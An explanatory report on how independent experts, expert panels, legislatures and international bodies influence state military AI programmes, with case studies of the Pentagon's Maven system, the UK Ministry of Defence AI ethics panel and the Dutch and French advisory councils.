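# How independent technical experts and international bodies can influence state military AI programmes

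## Military AI programmes, outside experts and what leverage means

A military AI programme is a state's work to develop, buy, test, field or use artificial intelligence (AI) for military purposes. The term covers software that sorts satellite images, weapons that pick their own targets, and much planning and logistics. Defence ministries run these programmes largely in secret, and the people in charge answer to ministers through a chain of command. Scientists on advisory panels, lawyers at the Red Cross and technical experts at the United Nations want the programmes to be safer but have no place in that chain. Whether such outsiders make any difference, and why some make more than others, depends as much on how governments make decisions as on the technology.

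For years, diplomats discussing military AI talked almost only about autonomous weapons. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls that an important but narrow field and notes that a General Assembly resolution in late 2024 recognised the much wider range of military uses. This wider view fits current practice, since armed forces already use purely advisory software on a very large scale.

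### A system that advises and a weapon that attacks

An AI decision-support system processes data and suggests targets or actions to a human, who decides. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is a well-documented example. It began in 2017 as a project to label drone footage. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir then expanded it into a full command platform. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the software takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. It draws yellow boxes round possible targets and blue outlines round friendly forces and no-strike zones, then proposes which weapon to use against each target. Palantir says humans still select and approve the targets.

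James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference in September 2026 that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 after the war with Iran began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Both men were promoting the system, and the user counts are imprecise. Tom's Hardware had reported only "more than 20,000" active users that spring.

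An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon adopted nearly the same wording in 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. Israel's Harpy, a small drone, is a standard example. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The drone circles until it detects a radar signal of a kind stored in its memory, then dives into the transmitter without anyone approving that particular strike. Harpy dates from the 1990s and doesn't need modern machine learning. Not all autonomous weapons rely on AI, as the Turkish news site Anews points out. It is harder to identify newer autonomous weapons with confidence, because public information often doesn't show how much a human did in a given attack.

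The most obvious risk in both kinds of system is misidentifying a target. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, told a House of Lords inquiry that an autonomous weapon might mistake a civilian for a lawful target, or fail to recognise a soldier who is out of the fight and therefore legally protected (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

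Loss of human control is harder to define, since a person can approve every strike and still control very little. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark, offers a usable definition of human agency. People exercise agency when they can understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do in its setting, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that affects how the system is used. An officer who has a few seconds to review each proposed strike may formally approve them all without having time to deliberate.

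Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs told the Lords inquiry that AI could increase the risk of escalation by shortening the time leaders have to decide and by producing actions that nobody can confidently attribute. He said his office worried most about this risk between nuclear-armed states.

Armed forces still want these systems. Boulanin listed the advantages that planners cite: speed, the ability to operate where radio links fail, endurance, greater precision, and coordination in large numbers. Ovink had told the same hearing earlier that nobody had yet demonstrated the gains in accuracy. But an outsider who asks for a limit is usually asking a government to give up something on Boulanin's list, and a good argument may not be enough to persuade it.

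### Where a programme can change

The AutoPractices Project, which gathered advice from 49 specialists, divides the life of a military AI system into nine overlapping stages. For studying outside influence, it helps to divide it by who can say no. This gives eight points, which do not always come in this order: the requirement, the contract, design, testing, legal review, fielding, the rules of use, and the review after an incident.

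Senior officials and service chiefs write the requirement, which states what the military wants, and the legislature funds it. In the United States, a small office for unmanned systems gained much of this power on 30 September 2026, when Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, launched Project Agincourt. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* suggests that the office may be the main point of influence over policy, funding advice and testing priorities for autonomous systems for the next few years. The AutoPractices participants' most basic advice was to use this stage, before anyone builds anything, to set the objectives and boundaries and identify the uses for which AI is unsuitable. Outsiders who get involved later tend to be limited to discussing details.

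A contract turns the requirement into obligations on a supplier. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, describes a March 2026 order under which the Army handles Maven's contracts and the Pentagon's AI office oversees the system. Suppliers sometimes try to set their own limits. Anthropic, whose Claude model Maven used, maintained that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

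President Trump later made such refusals harder. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he directed agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to temporary waivers. Suppliers are parties to the programme, not outside judges of it, but the episode shows a government trying to make objections easier to ignore.

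The developer's engineers control the design, along with the programme office that accepts or rejects their work. Small design choices matter a lot, such as how many steps lie between a yellow box on the screen and a strike, or whether the screen shows how uncertain the software is. AutoPractices recommends that developers record the biases and limits of their training data and build interfaces that let users notice when a system is going wrong.

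Military test organisations control testing. Ovink warned in 2023 that it was unclear whether proven methods existed for testing systems whose behaviour varies from run to run. Conditions in the field also differ from those on the test range, and a change in data or code can alter a system's behaviour after deployment. AutoPractices asks for continuous testing with independent audits, and warns against taking vendors' claims on trust. These audits are an obvious opportunity for outside experts, if the military lets them see the data.

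Legal review is a state's own check that a new weapon complies with international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges the states that have joined it to make this check when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The review must determine whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets at all. Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish the result or let anyone else examine it.

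The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Directive 3000.09, reissued as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds a separate procedure for autonomy. Reviewers check that a design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Outsiders can see very little of this procedure. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress can see a little more. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to report waivers from the directive to Congress, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews, a technology news site. A provision of this kind, summarised by ETO AGORA,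 an archive of AI law, requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

How much protection legal review gives is debatable. Boulanin told the Lords that it makes the military a comparatively slow sector, with safety mechanisms built into weapons procurement. But leaders can set deadlines for it. A Pentagon release on counter-drone weapons, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, generally gives lawyers ten days once they have the necessary information. Review can also be too narrow. Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the 2012 definition as long as a person approves each target, and a review of the missile alone will not catch errors in the software that chose where to send it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington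 think tank CSIS, argues that the targeting software should count as a weapon system in its own right. If governments accepted that, lawyers would review many more programmes.

Fielding puts the system in the hands of troops. Senior leaders authorise it, and commanders create the demand. The March order set Maven on course to become a Pentagon "program of record", with stable long-term funding. Mazol told the September conference that every command wanted it. Asking for a feature to be removed from a tool with a hundred thousand users in wartime is a much larger request than asking for it to be dropped from a draft requirement.

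Rules of use govern when, where and with whose approval forces may use a system. Military staffs write the doctrine, and commanders apply it. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the new version envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output and holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use. The most recent edition available to the public dates from 2018.

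In NSPM-11, the president also gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would contain the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego 2026). Even with a vote on the defence budget, which no expert panel has, Gallego could only ask the department for answers.

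After an incident, the armed forces normally investigate themselves. The Pentagon, for example, opened an inquiry into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Without the records, outsiders cannot determine whether software played any part in choosing that target. AutoPractices therefore recommends that forces log the targeting process and collect data while a system is in use, as flight recorders do on airliners, so that a later review can lead to the system being paused or withdrawn.

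### The kinds of outsider

An outside expert body is any group of specialists who judge a military AI programme from outside its chain of command, whether or not a government asked them to. The boundary is unclear in practice. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) published *Responsible by Design* (2025) as the independent judgement of its chair and 17 commissioners, but the Dutch foreign ministry had set up the commission, and six defence ministries sent comments during the drafting.

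| Kind of outsider | Who creates it | Main work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departmental panel | A defence ministry | Advises the ministry that appointed it | The British defence ministry's AI ethics panel |
| Statutory commission | A legislature, by law | Reports to legislators and government, then usually closes | US National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021 |
| Cleared scientists | A ministry or agency | Study secret technical problems | JASON, a group of academics who advise the US government |
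| Independent commission | A foreign ministry, foundation or institute | Publishes advice to states in general | GC REAIM |
| Red Cross | A humanitarian organisation with a role under the Geneva Conventions | Interprets the law of war and proposes new rules | International Committee of the Red Cross |
| UN forum | States | Discusses and sometimes negotiates rules | Expert talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) |
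| Inspectorate | States, by treaty | Checks on site that states keep an agreement | None for military AI; one exists for chemical weapons |

A departmental panel may get to comment on one system's design or testing. The Red Cross and the CCW talks focus mostly on the law applied in every legal review. This is slower but reaches many programmes at once.

### Influence and leverage

Outsiders influence a decision when the government decides differently than it would have without them. They may change a programme's timing or scale, as well as whether it goes ahead. Most of the difficulty in studying this influence lies in establishing what the government would otherwise have decided.

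Leverage is a standing ability to exert influence. Outsiders have it when a government would lose something it cares about by ignoring them. In a simple model, a ministry follows a panel's advice when it expects to lose more by ignoring the advice than by following it. Following the advice might mean giving up some speed or a capability its generals want, while ignoring it might mean losing a budget vote or the cooperation of an ally.

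A panel can change either *v* or *c*. If it shows by experiment that a weapon performs worse than the generals believed, *v* falls, perhaps below zero, and the ministry changes course because it has learned something. This is persuasion, which can produce influence without leverage. If legislators withhold money whenever the panel objects, *c* is high, and the ministry may give way even if it still thinks the panel is wrong. The main fault of this model is that it treats a ministry as a single decision-maker. In a real government, the general who loses the capability and the minister who faces the hostile vote are different people, and the outcome depends heavily on which of them decides.

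Access, formal authority and endorsement can each be mistaken for influence. Access is what a body can see or test, and an expert with full access may watch a programme for years without altering it. Formal authority is a legal power to decide, fund or forbid, such as Congress's power over the Pentagon's budget. Such a power changes little if its holders never use it and nobody expects them to. Endorsement is approval from the government, and it is probably the one that outsiders most often mistake for influence. The Dutch foreign and defence ministers wrote a warm foreword to the GC REAIM report. This shows that they welcomed the report, but it does not show whether the Dutch armed forces now buy, test or use anything differently because of it.

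### What would the government have done otherwise?

The counterfactual test is whether officials would have made the same decision without the outsiders' advice. The best evidence is usually a document written before the outsiders reported, such as a budget request, a draft requirement or a minute, which can show what officials then intended. The case for influence is good if the final decision departs from that intention and internal papers from the weeks between discuss the advice. It is stronger if the ministry lost money or prestige through the change, because governments seldom accept such losses for changes they wanted anyway. A comparison can also help if a similar programme in the same country had no outside scrutiny and took the other course.

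Officials' recollections deserve some caution. A minister may credit a panel to look open to advice or deny its effect to look firm, and panel members also have an interest in whether the panel is seen as influential. Counts of accepted recommendations are even weaker evidence, because a ministry can accept recommendations to do what it was already doing.

The new American targeting doctrine contains fresh material on reducing civilian harm and appeared within weeks of the Pentagon's announcement of the Minab inquiry, but the timing is weak evidence that outcry over the school produced the new text. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision came out of a multi-year process. That may be true, though a spokesperson could be expected to say so either way. Drafts from before the strike would show whether the material was already there.

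Suppose a defence ministry signs a contract in February for software that finds vehicles in drone video. The contract specifies a confirmation screen and a log. In June, a panel of academics appointed by the ministry to assess the project recommends that an operator confirm every target and that the system keep a log. The ministry accepts both recommendations in July, and the minister thanks the panel in parliament. The panel counts this as a success, but however good its advice was, it had no influence on those two points because they were already in the contract.

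The verdict would change if a few details of the story were different. Suppose the February contract let the operator wipe the log after 30 days, the panel asked for it to be kept for ten years, and the ministry paid the supplier to make the change. The panel would then have had influence, on a small matter that could become important after an incident. Or suppose that a year later, in the middle of a war, commanders ask to drop the confirmation screen, and the minister refuses because going against a published recommendation would be embarrassing. The advice would then have had an effect the following summer, although it had none in July. The test therefore has to specify a date as well as a decision.

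Influence can also leave no written record. If officials never propose a fully autonomous version of a system because they expect an expert panel to object in public, the panel has shaped the programme, but there may be no document to prove it. Strong leverage would often look like this, so a thin record does not show that a body is weak. In secret programmes, people outside will quite often be unable to tell whether a body had any influence.

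### Four conditions to examine

If leverage depends on what a government loses by ignoring advice, four conditions look the most promising. The first is a mandate, the written terms that fix what a body may examine, when and on whose initiative, and what must happen to its advice. The panel in the invented case might have done better with a right to see the contract before the ministry signed it. The second is access, because experts who have not seen the test results can offer only general principles, and a ministry can agree with those without giving anything up. The third is standing, which means that officials, legislators or rival states regard the body as credible. The fourth is somebody who will withhold money, votes or cooperation when the government ignores the advice, since experts themselves rarely control any of these.

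These conditions are a working analysis, not an established theory. They overlap. A body with good standing may win better access, and a strong mandate can make it harder for the minister to stay silent if it requires a public reply. They may also conflict, for instance when a government grants access in return for secrecy, which keeps the experts' objections from the legislators who could act on them. If outsiders plainly changed a weapons programme without one of the four conditions, that would be evidence that the condition is not necessary.

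## Mandate: what an expert body may examine and who must answer it

The terms of reference that a ministry writes before an expert body first meets determine much of what the body can achieve. Six clauses most affect its influence: what it may examine, who can start an inquiry, when it sees the work, who chairs it and picks its members, whether it may publish, and whether anyone has to reply. A ministry that controls all six can take advice from excellent experts for years with little risk of having to change a weapon as a result.

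### What each clause makes possible

If an expert body may examine named programmes as well as principles, it can go beyond telling a ministry that operators ought to understand the software they use, and say that the operators of a particular targeting tool don't. The ministry then has to fix the tool or find a reason not to. British departments outside defence sometimes let experts look at named programmes. The Government Digital Service, which builds software for the rest of government, has a panel on responsible AI that first met in March 2026. The panel's chair writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) that it has already advised the team behind Gov Voice, a reusable AI tool for public services, and programmes exploring AI tutors for pupils.

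If an expert body may only answer questions that officials ask, officials can avoid an awkward subject by not asking about it. They lose that option if the body has the right to start inquiries on its own initiative. The Government Digital Service terms offer a compromise, under which panel members help to identify the areas where government most needs advice.

A mandate's timing clause determines whether experts can advise before a contract is signed, while large changes are still cheap. The Home Office's *Artificial intelligence and emerging technologies working group* makes ethics advisers responsible for holding the department to account for considering ethics before it introduces new systems, so on paper they are involved before a system is fielded.

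The chair sets the agenda and sums up the discussion, and whoever appoints the members can decline to invite them back. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* has an independent chair and 14 external members. A senior official in the chair can take a good point straight to the people who run the programme, but may not want to if the point is unwelcome.

A right to publish lets an expert body put its advice in front of people who control money and votes. Without it, only the officials who requested the advice will read it, and they can drop it unnoticed. A duty to respond requires the government to answer, usually in public and by a deadline. Ministers can still reject the advice, but they have to give a reason that other people can check. The two clauses work best together, because a reply to secret advice puts no public pressure on the government.

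### The terms of the British panel

The UK Ministry of Defence set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021. Under its terms of reference, the panel is to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on the principles, policies and frameworks related to ethical AI in defence. The terms don't mention individual programmes. The panel has no decision-making authority and no formal place in the ministry's governance.

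Under the terms, the permanent secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, convenes and chairs the panel. The permanent secretary also advises ministers on AI ethics policy, so the experts' views reach ministers through an official. Members join by invitation only. Four senior defence figures sit with them, including the chief scientific adviser and a deputy chief of the defence staff. The secretariat is the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which drafted the ethical principles the panel reviewed. It supplies the briefing and evidence and keeps the minutes.

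The ministry invited an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems, several academics and a likely critic, Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for stricter rules on weapons.

Members receive agendas and papers at least 48 hours before a formal meeting. They may not share the ministry's papers with anyone else without permission, so a philosopher on the panel may have only two days to assess a technical claim and may not be able to show it to an outside engineer. Formal meetings take place at most once a quarter, although the chair can add others if needed, and members commit to an average of two hours a quarter. Members may discuss defence AI in general terms but not disclose details of their discussions. The terms provide for minutes but do not provide for publishing them, although anyone can request them under freedom of information law.

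The most generous clause in the terms lets members see relevant documents before the ministry publishes them, which gives them a chance to change the text. But the terms do not oblige the ministry to answer their advice or explain why it rejected any of it. According to the minutes of the first meeting, in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, officials said that members should feel welcome to bring topics for discussion. This does not entitle a member to have a topic examined.

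### Eleven meetings in nearly five years

At that meeting the permanent secretary, Sir Stephen Lovegrove, described the panel as a permanent source of scrutiny. Officials expected the panel to meet often at first and then quarterly. The dates below come from the ministry's minutes and from papers that Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, obtained under freedom of information law.

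| Meeting | Date | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March 2021 | Draft ethical principles |
| 2 | 26 March 2021 | Revised draft principles |
| 3 | 7 October 2021 | How to put the principles into practice |
| 4 | 5 July 2022 | The new defence AI strategy; putting the principles into practice |
| 5 | 19 April 2023 | A draft document on implementation |
| 6 | Between April 2023 and January 2024 | Included a member's research on battlefield triage |
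| 7 | 25 January 2024 | A House of Lords report; the triage project; the panel's future |
| 8 | 24 May 2024 | Rollout of the ministry's AI directive; urgent purchases |
| 9 | 26 September 2024 | A training tool; an ethics risk toolkit |
| 10 | 19 February 2025 | AI agents |
| 11 | 3 December 2025 | A policy refresh; AI in targeting decisions |

The period from the first meeting to the eleventh is 57 months, or 19 quarters, so the panel met a little more than half as often as a quarterly cycle would require. The minutes give two hours for each of the ninth and tenth meetings and an hour and a half for the eleventh. If all eleven fell within that range, the total is

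11 × 1.5 = 16.5 hours to 11 × 2 = 22 hours,

or about three and a half to four and a half hours a year. Much of this went on presentations. The sum leaves out comments that members sent between meetings, which the terms expect of them and which may have been substantial. Even so, a group with 22 hours cannot examine a ministry's AI programmes one by one, whatever its terms allow.

The panel's later chairs were also less senior. Lovegrove chaired the first meeting as permanent secretary. Laurence Lee, the second permanent secretary, one rank lower, chaired the third, and a director general chaired the fifth. Drone Wars UK read this as a sign that top officials were losing interest. The role returned to a second permanent secretary, Paul Lincoln, in 2024 and early 2025. But by December 2025 the chief scientific adviser was standing in for another director general, and the ministry had not confirmed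 who would chair the panel in future.

### What the panel shaped

The best case for the panel's influence rests on the principles the ministry published in June 2022. The draft members saw in March 2021 had five headings: humanity, accountability, explainability or understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Several members disliked "humanity" because they thought it was unclear and too close to the existing language of the law of war. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher, argued that accountability and responsibility differed and that moral responsibility should come first. The published version changed the first two headings to human-centricity and responsibility. Members had also proposed a separate principle on human control, but the ministry kept the number at five.

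This is roughly the kind of evidence the counterfactual test requires, with a draft from before the advice and a changed text after it. But the changes may have other explanations. The ministry had already consulted more than 120 people from over 80 organisations, and officials themselves had asked the panel whether the humanity principle differed enough from the law of war, so they evidently had doubts about it. The Ministry of Defence says on its web page about the panel that the panel's expertise "underpinned" the principles. It is safer to conclude that members probably changed some wording but failed to get the structural change they asked for.

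Their part in later policy is harder to trace. The Ministry of Defence followed the principles in 2024 with Joint Service Publication 936, a directive that sets more detailed rules for AI across defence (*Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025*, 2025). The panel had discussed a draft on implementation in April 2023, but the ministry blacked out most of that discussion before releasing the papers. When the panel met in May 2024, the directive was already in force inside the ministry. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* minutes from that meeting record that officials wanted advice on carrying it out "rather than taking feedback on the text".

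At the same meeting, officials expected that forces would one day want to buy AI systems through the fast route for urgent wartime purchases, and they asked how the checks should adapt. One answer was that trading away robustness and reliability for speed would be questionable. Another was that a system may need to be easier to explain if a rushed purchase leaves less time for testing.

The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* for September 2024 describe a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, which scientists from Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, presented to the panel. A project team starts with a quick triage and must consult specialists if the risk scores medium or higher. High scores need approval from someone more senior. Members asked who would keep the risk log up to date and where teams would find the necessary expertise, and suggested fewer options at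 the second stage. The toolkit was unfinished, so these comments could have changed it, but the minutes don't record whether they did.

The panel's minutes hardly mention specific programmes. The main exception is a drone to help medics sort casualties, a university research project that a panel member presented himself. In October 2024 the Ministry of Defence announced Asgard, which aims to help the army find and strike targets faster, and in January 2026 it named 26 companies that would develop decision-support software for it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). The panel met twice between those dates. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* for February 2025 cover AI agents in general, and those for December cover policy and AI targeting aids in general. Neither set mentions Asgard. Minutes are summaries,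 so somebody may have raised it, but there is no sign that the ministry asked the panel to judge it.

### Members who wanted a stronger panel

Taddeo described these limits to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapons in 2023. Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* quotes her evidence at length. She supported the panel and thought defence organisations needed such bodies. But she said members had so far only commented on drafts, and that in an hour and a half they "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues. She wanted a second body, with "a stick, so to speak", that could review or veto operations.

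In January 2024, Ministry of Defence officials said they were studying Taddeo's proposal for an ethics board with greater decision-making powers, according to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* minutes. The board would have decided how far a use of AI could fall short of the ethical requirements, depending on the size of the risk. The minutes of the four later meetings don't mention such a board.

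Members had more success with transparency, but not on their own. Taddeo told the Lords that transparency came up at every meeting, but the ministry kept the minutes private until Drone Wars UK obtained the early ones and the Lords recommended more openness. In November 2023 the ministry wrote to the Lords committee that it was exploring publication, and by May 2024 it had published minutes and promised to continue. Members had given the same advice for years, but now a parliamentary committee was asking, and the ministry had to answer it.

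In December 2025, the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel met for the first time in more than nine months. The *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* record members' view that the ministry could do more to make time for the panel by holding such meetings more often. The chair noted that the secretariat would draw up a plan of future meetings.

### The replacement

Six months later, the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to get AI tools to the forces faster, with exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. The same statement promises a new AI Expert Advisory Group of "technical, frontier, ethical and operational delivery experts", building on the ethics panel.

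It is not entirely clear whether this closed the panel. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026), by the campaign organisation Drone Wars UK, says that the ministry has replaced the panel with the new group. That is the natural reading, but the government's statement doesn't say so outright, and the ministry's web page describes the panel in the present tense. Since the government made its promise, the prime minister and defence secretary who launched the taskforce have both left their posts, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The UK Parliament's *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms* (2026) had also set out changes to other defence bodies in April.

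The announcement lists the kinds of expert the ministry wants but none of the six clauses. It leaves open who will chair the group, whether members can raise subjects themselves, and whether anybody will publish the minutes. With more engineers and a remit over the taskforce's projects, the group could be stronger than the old panel, but it could also end up providing technical help without permission to object.

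Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that month that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. Under the old panel's terms, officials could have made that change without consulting its members, unless they planned to publish something relevant.

### Governments that owe a reply

Unlike the panel, British parliamentary committees are owed a response. By convention, the government answers their reports within two months. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes the latest case, in which a committee on human rights made 20 recommendations on AI law. The Lords committee on AI in weapons received its answer in early 2024. It had told the government to proceed with caution, and ministers replied, in Computer Weekly's summary, that caution was already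 embedded throughout their approach. A duty to respond can't prevent a polite refusal like this one, but it does put a statement on the record that legislators can quote if the ministry later acts without caution.

Dutch law requires the government to respond to its expert councils. Two of them, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the Advisory Committee on Public International Law, reported jointly on autonomous weapons in 2015 and again in 2021. Both are permanent and chaired by outside experts. Ministers or parliament can ask them for advice, and they can also start inquiries themselves. Their reports are public. Under the framework act that governed both reports, the responsible minister had three months to tell parliament what the government thought of each one.

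In 2015 the councils argued that humans must keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons and could do so through the choices they make before launch. They opposed a moratorium as impractical. By 2021 they had changed their position and recommended a ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for partly autonomous ones. The government replied in March 2016 and June 2022, about five and six months after the reports. It missed the deadline both times, with no obvious penalty for the ministers, but both replies were public and went through the recommendations. A British panel member, by contrast, could find out what had become of her advice only by asking at the next meeting.

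The 2022 reply broadly accepted the approach of a ban plus regulation, and Dutch diplomats argued for it in Geneva. Other European governments were moving the same way, so it is hard to say how much difference the councils made. Like the British panel, the councils advised on policy, and their statutory right to a reply did not let them examine particular drones or targeting systems.

The French defence ethics committee falls between these models. Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, launched it in January 2020 with 18 civilian and military members. A senior figure from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, chaired it. At the minister's request, the committee gave an opinion on autonomous weapons, published in April 2021. It rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning those that can change their own rules of engagement without any human control. It accepted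 weapons with some autonomous functions, on conditions meant to keep commanders responsible.

The rejection is weak evidence of influence, because Parly had already said in April 2019 that France would not let a fully autonomous machine decide over life and death. If the committee changed anything, it was probably in the second category, where it offered the ministry a line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy and a list of safeguards. An opinion like this can also make a programme easier to pursue, because a minister who wants to buy partial autonomy can cite respected outsiders who have said it is acceptable under conditions.

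### Does a narrow mandate buy candour?

Terms as tight as the British ones can be defended, because officials have less reason to hide unfinished work from a panel that they know can't stop a programme or publicise a disagreement. The minutes of the first meeting give this some support. Officials brought a rough draft and listed its possible faults themselves, including whether their language on levels of human control weakened the principle of accountability, and members answered bluntly. A ministry facing a panel with a veto would more likely have sent a finished text approved by its lawyers.

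However, frankness seems to come from private discussion, and a mandate can let a body discuss named programmes in private as well as principles. It can also let the body publish its conclusions without saying who said what. The ministry has in effect tried part of this. The 2021 minutes attach initials to most remarks, while those from 2024 onwards mostly leave the speakers out. Publication did not stop members from complaining in December 2025 that the government's defence review had missed an opportunity on the law and norms of military AI. They may have held back other things, but nobody outside the room could know.

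Advice on principles can reach individual programmes, although critics of narrow mandates sometimes say it never does. Under Joint Service Publication 936, every team that develops or uses AI must assess the ethical risks, and the toolkit ties those assessments to the five principles. A project team in 2025 can therefore face a question based on a heading that the panel helped to rewrite in 2021. The ministry took almost two years to get from the principles to the directive, and Drone Wars UK complained that AI projects were going ahead in the meantime.

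The panel could not find out whether any project had changed because of those questions. In February 2025 an official said the unit intended to bring a general analysis of the ministry's AI assurance statements to the next meeting, but the minutes of that meeting don't record one. So the bargain looks reasonable for a ministry that has no principles yet and wants frank help writing them. It gets worse for the outsiders once the principles exist, because the remaining questions are mostly about whether particular systems meet them.

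## Access: clearances, test data and secrecy

The British ethics panel spent its meetings on draft policies and presentations, which let it judge whether a principle made sense but not whether any particular targeting tool worked. An expert's opinion of a weapon is little more reliable than the evidence behind it, and the people who run the programme usually decide what evidence the expert gets.

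### Six levels of access

| What outsiders get | What they can find out | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | That a programme exists, roughly what it costs, and which rules its owners have announced | Whether anyone follows the rules |
| Briefings | What officials intend and which problems they admit | Whether the system does what the officials think it does |
| Classified papers | The exact requirement, the contract terms and the known faults | Faults that nobody has looked for |
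| Test results | How often the system failed in the conditions the testers chose | How it copes with other conditions |
| The ability to run their own tests | How it behaves in cases the outsiders choose | How tired people use it in a war |
| Incident records | What the screen showed on the day, and who did what | How often the same thing happens without anyone noticing |

Most outsiders see only public documents. Drone Wars UK has compiled a list of 26 British military AI programmes, which it believes is the first published. The defence ministry refused to give the group or the national press any details of three Royal Air Force programmes on the list, called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. An MP could use the list to ask about Organon in parliament, but wouldn't know what the programme does.

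Outsiders can ask questions in a briefing, but the briefer chooses which facts to present. During the war with Iran, the Pentagon mainly reported figures such as the number of targets hit, according to an Atlantic article summarised in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). A memo of 3 March ended support for congressional visits to the region unless Pete Hegseth personally approved them. The Pentagon refused to let Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, visit Al Udeid, the air base in Qatar that houses the regional headquarters. It also refused base visits to Joni Ernst, a Republican. Murphy asked how Congress could decide whether to fund a war that it couldn't see.

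Classified papers let experts compare what officials say in briefings with what officials tell each other. Experts learn more from test results and from running new tests, because these concern the system itself.

Outsiders also need incident records, because without them they may not know that AI was involved. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle that human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two farm labourers died and a third man, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the US radio network NPR, but never released the results. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports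 that few people knew at the time that Maven was in use there, and that its part in the attack came out only years later. Anyone studying the strike in 2020 would have asked about the helicopter crews and the commander, but would have had no reason to ask about software.

### What a clean test record proves

Imagine that a ministry shows a panel the test record of a program that recognises military vehicles. The program made no mistakes in *n* trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent of each other, the chance of a record that clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The panel wants to know the highest failure rate that is still plausible. By the usual convention, it rules out any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so it solves

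(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a program completes n trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 clean trials, testers can say only that the program probably fails less than about 10% of the time. They need about 300 clean trials to show a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. If the program fails once, they need about 470 trials in all to show a rate below 1%.

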